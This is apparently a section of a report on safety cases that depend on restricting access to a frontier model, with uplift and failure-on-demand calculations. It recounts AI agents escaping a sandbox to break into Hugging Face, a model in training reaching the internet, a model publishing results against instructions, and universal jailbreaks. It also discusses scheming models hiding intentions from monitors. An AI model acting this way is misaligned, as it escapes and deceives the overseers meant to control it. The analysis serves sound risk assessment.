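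Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its break-ins. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the Risk Report relies on Anthropic noticing if its models misbehave, although Anthropic missed these incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed them either.

A developer can also restrict its own use of a model. Transformer reports that OpenAI stopped using an unreleased model internally after it ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private and posted them online. OpenAI later improved the safeguards and resumed internal use. The company acted on its own evidence to withdraw a model its staff liked, which is some support for claim C2.1. But no paying customers lost anything, and OpenAI disclosed the episode at least 10 weeks later.

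The law gives outsiders little help in checking such decisions. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, but they can file the reports privately and the law sets no minimum standard for their contents. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the Hugging Face break-in would apparently not count as a reportable incident under this law or similar laws in New York and Illinois. To judge whether a developer can restrict its own staff and agents, a reviewer therefore has to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

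### How long a restriction stays useful

A restriction achieves little once attackers can download a model that is just as helpful. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI estimated that the gap was four to seven months for cyber tasks.

A downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November 2026 if these lags are counted from April 7. It could come later if, as Mowshowitz thinks, the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary releases combined.

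The lag begins when a closed model reaches a given level of ability, not when its developer restricts access. A developer that restricts a new model from the first day might keep the ability from attackers for the full four to seven months. If it releases the model publicly, discovers a universal jailbreak three months later and withdraws the model immediately, it has one to four months left. By month seven, withdrawing the model may only inconvenience customers. Restricting access therefore becomes less useful as a fallback the longer the model has been in service, even if the developer can still do it in a few hours.

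Attackers may not have to wait for an open model, because another company's closed model could be as capable as the restricted one and much easier to jailbreak. The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies widely between companies.

The security experts who protested against the suspension of Fable 5 thought substitutes already existed in June. Their letter, quoted by Associated Press, called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The experts' experience with other models is good evidence about everyday tasks such as reviewing code, but weaker evidence about the hardest attacks. On AISI's simulated network in December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, so a model that can substitute for another in routine work may be useless for a difficult break-in.

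### Uplift falls while total risk rises

When substitutes for a developer's model appear, the developer's uplift falls because its model adds less to what attackers already have, but the total risk rises because attackers have more help. The invented example can show both effects if every novice uses the most helpful model available. Novices succeed 0.13 times a year without AI and 0.86 times with the developer's unsafeguarded model.

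| Best model anyone can download | Successes per year if the developer withdraws its model | Successes per year if its safeguards have failed | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Much less helpful | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Slightly less helpful | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Equally helpful | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |

In the third row, uplift is below the 0.20 threshold even though the developer's safeguards have failed completely. The developer could truthfully say that its model did not raise the risk above the threshold, and withdrawing the model would prevent only 0.16 successes a year. But novices would succeed more than five times as often as they did without AI.

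A series of releases could raise the total in the same way without any developer exceeding its threshold. If four companies released models one after another and each added 0.17 successes a year, the total would rise from 0.13 to 0.81. Each company's safety case could be correct if its baseline included the earlier models. Against a baseline with no AI, the second release would already exceed the threshold, because the first two models together would add 0.34 successes a year.

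A developer can report risk against both baselines instead of choosing one. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's August Risk Report for giving both the absolute risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk its models add given that other developers' models exist. The marginal figure helps a developer decide whether to restrict its own model. Governments need the absolute figure because they must deal with the combined effect of every model.

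### Whether a delay helps defenders

A restriction that lasts only a few months could still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare. Project Glasswing was meant to let them do this. According to IBTimes UK, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.

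The Firefox figure is the more useful of the two because it is a count of repaired flaws, and repairs last longer than the restriction. Once users have installed the update, attackers can't exploit those 271 flaws, whether they use Mythos Preview, a stolen copy of it or an open model released the following year. The restriction can therefore still reduce total risk after it has stopped reducing the developer's uplift.

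However, the head start helps defenders only if attackers don't get the model during it. If Bloomberg's account is right, outsiders had Mythos Preview as early as Anthropic's partners did. They seem to have been curious rather than malicious, so defenders probably lost nothing, but a criminal group with the same access would have had the model as soon as defenders did. Fortune (2026) concluded more broadly from the breach that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. A head start of a few months is also little help to an organisation that takes that long to install updates.

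The case for delay is also much stronger for software than for biology. Mozilla can fix its browser and distribute the update within weeks. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than four to seven months, and nobody would know beforehand which pathogen to prepare for. A developer that restricts a model with dangerous biological abilities would need to name a defence other than vaccines, such as better screening of DNA orders, and show that it could be ready before an open model caught up.

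## Estimating how much risk reduction can be claimed

An access restriction fails if the developer applies it too late, or if attackers still reach the model afterwards. A developer that claims in its safety case that the restriction reduces risk has to estimate the probability of each failure, and these two probabilities are enough for a rough calculation.

### The calculation

Let $p$ be the chance that the developer does not apply the restriction in time after its safeguards collapse. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that still reach the model once the restriction is in place. If $U$ is the uplift of the unsafeguarded model, the remaining uplift is:

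$$U_{\text{left}}=U\left[p+(1-p)q\right]$$

With probability $p$, the restriction comes too late, every attempt has the unsafeguarded model's help, and uplift rises to $U$. Otherwise, only the share $q$ of attempts has that help.

In the invented example, $U$ is 0.73 additional successful attacks per year and the risk threshold is 0.20, so the bracket can be at most 0.20/0.73, or about 27%.

Suppose $p$ is 10% and $q$ is 5%. The bracket is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the remaining uplift is about 0.106, which is 6.9 times lower than without the fallback. Even a perfect barrier, with $q$ at zero, would lower uplift only to 0.073, a tenfold reduction, because the developer fails to put the barrier up in time in 10% of cases.

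| Restriction too late ($p$) | Attempts that get through ($q$) | Remaining uplift | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.007 | 100 times |
| 1% | 5% | 0.043 | 17 times |
| 10% | 0 | 0.073 | 10 times |
| 10% | 5% | 0.106 | 6.9 times |
| 10% | 25% | 0.237 | 3.1 times |
| 30% | 0 | 0.219 | 3.3 times |

The last two rows are above the threshold. Vetting that excludes three-quarters of attempts keeps uplift at 0.18 if the developer applies it from the first day. If the developer instead holds the vetting in reserve and has a 10% chance of applying it too late, uplift is 0.237.

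### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out harm that happens before the developer cuts off access. If uplift rises evenly over twelve months, a developer that restricts access on day 60 is in time, because uplift has reached only 0.19. But by then the model has added about 0.02 expected successes. Attackers also keep what they have learned, so uplift fades gradually after the restriction. A cautious developer would add the expected harm from before and after the restriction to the result.

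In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, since it treats a restriction that comes a day late as if it never came.

A more serious problem is that defining $q$ as a share of attempts assumes all attempts are equally dangerous. People who can get past vetting may also be better at the rest of the attempt. If the 5% of attempts that get through are four times as likely to succeed as the average, they account for 20% of the risk. The remaining uplift is then 0.204, just above the threshold. It is safer to define $q$ as a share of the risk.

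The formula also leaves out the probability that the safeguards collapse, because the worst-case assumption sets it to 100%. The result therefore describes a year when they collapse rather than an average year. If the safeguards collapsed in one year out of four, average uplift would be about 0.09, since uplift is 0.08 in years when they hold. But a developer would need to know how often collapses happen to rely on this average, and it made the worst-case assumption because it doesn't know.

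### Probability of failure on demand

Safety engineers would call $p$ a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective measure fails when needed. They use the term for equipment that normally does nothing, such as a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high. A seized valve looks the same as a working one, so the operator discovers the fault only by testing the valve or in an emergency. When a test finds a fault, the fault has existed for half the time between tests on average. If a valve seizes about once every ten years and the operator tests it once a year, it is out of order about 5% of the time. Testing it every three months would reduce this to 1.25%.

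A developer's means of restricting access can also stop working without anyone noticing. The manager with the authority to withdraw the model might leave the company, or a software update might break the switch that sends requests to a weaker model. A cloud company might start offering the model before anyone adds that company to the shutdown procedure. A developer that rehearsed restricting access only once, before release, would have little idea a year later whether its fallback still worked.

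IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For functions that an operator needs no more than once a year, they are:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

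A fallback with a $p$ of 10% falls just short of the lowest level, as measures that depend on people often do. Engineers in the process industries usually assume that an operator who has to respond to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, even with training and enough time. A developer whose managers have to debate a withdrawal would struggle to justify a lower figure.

The levels apply to a whole safety function, including the sensor that detects the danger, the logic that decides what to do, and the valve that closes. For an access restriction, the equivalent parts are detecting the jailbreak, deciding to act, and cutting off access. Suppose the developer has a 20% chance of detecting the jailbreak too late, a 5% chance of deciding too late, and a 1% chance that the switch that cuts off access fails. Then $p$ is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 25%. With $q$ at 5%, uplift would be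 0.208, slightly above the threshold. A perfect switch would lower uplift only to 0.203, but halving the chance of late detection would lower it to 0.143.

This calculation probably favours the developer, because slow detection also leaves less time for the decision. It is still useful for deciding what to improve. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to model residual risk against a baseline with no safeguards, and suggests varying the inputs to find which matter most.

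### How much testing a claim needs

A developer can estimate $p$ by running drills. If $p$ were 10%, the developer would pass any one drill with a probability of 90%, and 29 independent drills in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Passing all 29 therefore gives 95% confidence that $p$ is below 10%. To show with the same confidence that $p$ is below 1%, the developer would have to pass 299 in a row. If it failed one drill, it would need 46 drills in total to show that $p$ is below 10%, and 473 to show that it is below 1%.

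The invented example requires fewer drills. With $q$ at 5%, uplift stays under the threshold as long as $p$ is below 23.6%, and 12 successful drills would support that bound on $p$ with 95% confidence. At one drill a month, 12 drills would take a year, 29 would take almost two and a half years, and 299 would take about 25 years.

Few models stay in service that long. Fable 5.2 came out five months after Fable 5. A developer would have to count drills it ran with earlier models, which is reasonable for testing the switch and the staff but less so for testing detection, because jailbreaks for a new model may look different to the company's monitors.

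These numbers also hold only if the drills are independent and realistic. If a developer runs 29 drills in one week with the same people on duty, it learns little more than it would from one or two. Staff who know about a drill beforehand will react faster than usual. Drills also can't reproduce the pressure on a manager who is about to take a profitable product away from millions of customers.

Testing the parts separately would help. The developer can switch off a test copy of the service 299 times in a night, and can test detection every week with the red team's new jailbreaks. The decision to restrict access is the hardest part to test, but a developer could make it more predictable with a rule that restricts access automatically unless a named manager objects within a set time.

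### The restrictions on record

Only a few publicly documented real events can be compared with such drills. Several come from earlier in 2026, including the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview by contractors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

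| Event in 2026 | How the danger came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview, April | Outside tip, after about two weeks of access | Contained within 90 minutes |
| Bypass of Fable 5, June | Report from Amazon's researchers | Withdrawn within five hours of a written government order |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's monitoring did not flag it | Too late to prevent the break-in |
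| OpenAI model reaching the internet, September | Monitoring, within 15 minutes | Human review three minutes later, then an 11-day halt |

No developer in these cases discovered a universal jailbreak for a public model and restricted access by its own decision, so the cases provide almost no direct evidence about $p$. Even if a reviewer generously counted three of them as successes and the Hugging Face attack as the only failure, the 95% upper limit on $p$ would be about 75%. A perfect barrier would then leave an uplift of up to 0.55.

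The cases suggest that detection is the least reliable step, since cutting off access took hours at most once someone had decided to do it.

OpenAI has tried to show that its detection has improved by replaying the recorded activity of the July attack through its new monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. According to Business Today, this was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But this is one success, on an attack whose details OpenAI knew when it expanded the monitoring. A reviewer would learn more from attacks that the monitoring team had never seen.

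OpenAI has also made stopping a model faster. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running in the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is fail-safe, meaning that the models also stop if it goes down. IT之家 adds that the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own way to stop a job.

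A similar system for customers could make a failed switch very unlikely, but in the example above that would lower uplift only from 0.208 to 0.203. The 35 seconds are counted from a decision, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the danger. A developer might also hesitate to make a public service fail-safe, because every unnecessary stop would interrupt its customers.

### When one event defeats both the safeguards and the fallback

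A developer usually measures $p$ and $q$ while its safeguards are working. The safety case depends on their values after the safeguards have failed, and the event that defeated the safeguards may have made both values worse.

Identity checks are a likely cause of safeguards and access restriction failing together, because a developer may use the same checks to make bans last and to decide which customers keep their access in an emergency. If criminals find a cheap way to pass the checks with forged documents, they can replace banned accounts, which weakens the safeguards, and some of them will also count as verified users when the developer restricts access. If 30% of attempts get through instead of 5%, uplift rises from 0.106 to 0.27.

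Shared monitoring has a similar effect on $p$. Suppose a developer responds too late to 5% of ordinary jailbreaks, but one in five universal jailbreaks also hides the conversation from the monitors. If the developer never finds those in time, $p$ is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 24%. With $q$ at 5%, uplift is then 0.203. If the red team had used only ordinary jailbreaks in the drills, the developer would have measured $p$ as 5%.

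Industrial engineers often describe this problem with a number called the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If two protective systems each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time. That rises to about 1.8% with a beta factor of 10%, and to about 5.3% with a beta factor of 50%. Engineers commonly use values between 1% and 10% for industrial equipment, choosing lower ones when the systems are physically separate and use different technology.

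Nobody has established a beta factor for AI safeguards. It may be much higher than in industry, because attackers look for methods that defeat every safeguard at once, while industrial causes of failure such as rust aren't deliberate. A developer can lower it by choosing a fallback that works differently from the safeguards. For example, usage limits and withdrawing the model don't depend on reading the content of a request. Neither does monitoring for logins from unexpected places, which the Frontier Model Forum suggests for users with special access.

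The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing controls separately and together, since parts that work on their own can still fail in combination. A combined test of the fallback would start with a jailbreak that has defeated the classifiers and an attacker who already has several verified accounts. The developer would then measure how long detection takes and how many of those accounts keep access after the restriction.

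### OpenAI's four layers

In November 2026, OpenAI said it relied on four layers of protection, including alignment (training a model to behave as intended), monitoring, and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment).

OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and controls in the surrounding system as the model gains broader access. During training, it keeps models off the live internet and runs them in virtual machines with limited privileges. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

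The sandbox and the monitoring both failed in July, but only the sandbox failed in September. Two incidents are too few to estimate how often these layers fail together, though the September incident shows that monitoring can still work when the sandbox fails.

Alignment and monitoring are harder to treat as independent. OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring works best on a model that reveals its intentions in its written reasoning. A model that learned to hide its intentions could appear well aligned in tests and also evade monitoring once deployed. Sandboxing is more independent, because a network barrier blocks a connection whatever the model intends. But a model that customers use to browse the web or edit their files can't be as isolated as one in training. So as access widens, OpenAI depends more on alignment and monitoring, the layers most likely to fail together.

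For misuse by customers, the shared weakness is a universal jailbreak, because wording that gets past the model's refusals may also mislead a monitor that reads the conversation. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models in most internal and external settings. A reviewer would want to know which settings are unmonitored, because an attacker with a jailbreak would look for them.

OpenAI says it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. To claim a specific reduction in risk, it would also need to estimate how often the protections fail together. Four protections that each failed 10% of the time would all fail once in 10,000 cases if their failures were independent. If 5% of attacks defeated all four, the combined failure rate would be about 500 times higher.

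### Confidence in the whole argument

A developer that passes 12 drills can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 23.6%. These two percentages are easy to confuse. The 23.6% is a claim about the fallback, and the 95% is how confident a reader can be in that claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the 95% to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20.

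They tested two ways of working out confidence in a whole argument from confidence in its parts. One multiplies together the confidence in each part. The other adds up the doubts about the parts and subtracts the total from 100%. They applied both to seven components of a safety case about cyber misuse. With either method, 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in every component.

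The simplified tree of the example safety case has eight claims at the lowest level. If a reviewer were 90% confident in each, multiplying those confidences would give 43% confidence in the top claim, and subtracting the eight 10% doubts from 100% would give only 20%. To be 95% confident in the top claim, the reviewer would need about 99.4% confidence in each lowest-level claim. The developer's own policy can't justify confidence close to that in the claim that the developer will act in time.

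A developer could raise its overall confidence by claiming less. It could claim that it will fail to correct a dangerous deployment within a month at most 24% of the time, rather than that it will always succeed, and use that figure in the risk calculation. Barrett and colleagues think it might help to include the probability in the claim, and also to support a claim with several kinds of evidence. For detection, a developer could combine the results of unannounced drills with records of how quickly its monitors noticed jailbreaks that bounty hunters later reported.

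Some inputs will remain matters of judgement. For these, Barrett and colleagues propose a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them over several rounds. Their version uses language models instead of human experts, so that others can repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. This doesn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate, because the models may share the same mistakes if they learned from similar data.

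### Whether such estimates are worth making

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases strong enough for the most dangerous systems. Such a case would be a thorough, auditable argument that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps under 0.25% over its lifetime. If companies build AI within four years that outperforms top human experts, he thinks each is less than 20% likely to produce such a case.

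One reason is that such a company would have to protect its weights against the most determined operations of the most capable states. Another is scheming, in which a model works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt thinks even unusually favourable evidence might only lower his estimate of scheming to about 3%. The company would then need further evidence strong enough to reduce the risk by a factor of about 12.

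He also expects companies to go ahead without such a safety case. Waiting for one could take many years, and a company that waited alone would fall behind its competitors. Greenblatt thinks a relatively responsible company often shouldn't wait, because it could use its models to reduce the risks from others. He therefore worries about researchers spending time on tests that would support a safety case if the results were good but change nothing if they were bad.

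Events since then partly support Greenblatt. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. OpenAI did halt its most capable models for 11 days in September, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). This shows that a leading company will sometimes stop voluntarily, but 11 days is very short compared with the years Greenblatt has in mind.

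Greenblatt's argument has less force against a safety case like the one in the invented example. The developer there has to show that a fallback removes about three-quarters of the uplift the model gives one type of attacker on one route to harm, and it can switch the model off. It doesn't have to rule out scheming or reduce total risk to a fraction of a percent. Greenblatt considers safety cases for less demanding levels of risk more feasible, though he doubts they would change companies' behaviour much.

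A rough estimate can also improve decisions without proving that a model is safe. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but concluded that trying leads to better safety cases. In the invented example, the calculation favours work on detection over a faster switch, and this holds for a wide range of inputs. It also rules out some claims, such as a hundredfold reduction in risk from a fallback that nobody has rehearsed.

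Greenblatt prefers to call this kind of work risk analysis, and would probably accept much of it under that name. His objection to tests that change nothing still applies. A developer can answer it by stating, before the drills begin, what it will do if the results are poor, such as limiting the model to vetted customers until $p$ is low enough.

### Outside review of a safety case

Developers who write their own safety cases have reasons to overlook weaknesses in them. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, report what six outside reviewers found in Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with the company.

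DeepMind had argued that a model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm without any stealth. In two such cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a mistake. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

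These examples weaken a claim that the rest of DeepMind's argument depended on. The example safety case similarly depends on claim C1, which allows for only one route to harm. A reviewer should look for other routes before checking the calculation, because even an accurate estimate of $p$ and $q$ for one route gives no information about the others.

The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or described exactly what system the argument covered. The case applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument, which made their criticism possible.

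Outside experts are getting more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine internal models and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at the company. OpenAI can't ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

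These first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they may produce good evidence about OpenAI's monitoring without testing how quickly the company could restrict customers' access.

### A reviewer's checklist

The following questions adapt the recommendations of both groups of researchers to a safety case that relies on access restriction. Both groups use "defeater" to mean a doubt that could undermine an argument.

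- What decision does the safety case support, and who makes it?
- Which harms, attackers and routes does it cover, and do other safety cases cover the rest?
- What does the risk threshold measure, and why is that level acceptable?
- Which version of the model does the argument cover, with which tools? Can the developer cut off every way of reaching it, including cloud partners and contractors?
- How long does the argument remain valid, and what would end its validity sooner?
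- What routes to harm do the reviewers find when they make their own list, and which of them has the developer missed?
- Is the evidence as rigorous as the severity of the harm requires?
- How many unannounced drills has the developer run from detection to cut-off, how many did it fail, and how many took place at night or on holidays?
- How did the developer estimate $q$, and did it allow for the possibility that the people who get through are more dangerous than average?
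- Which staff, software and identity checks serve both the safeguards and the fallback, and has the developer tested the fallback with those already defeated?
- Which defeaters remain? The developer should deal first with those that are likely to be true, would change the conclusion, and take little effort to resolve.
- What has the developer promised to do if $p$ or $q$ turns out to be higher than it claimed, and by when?
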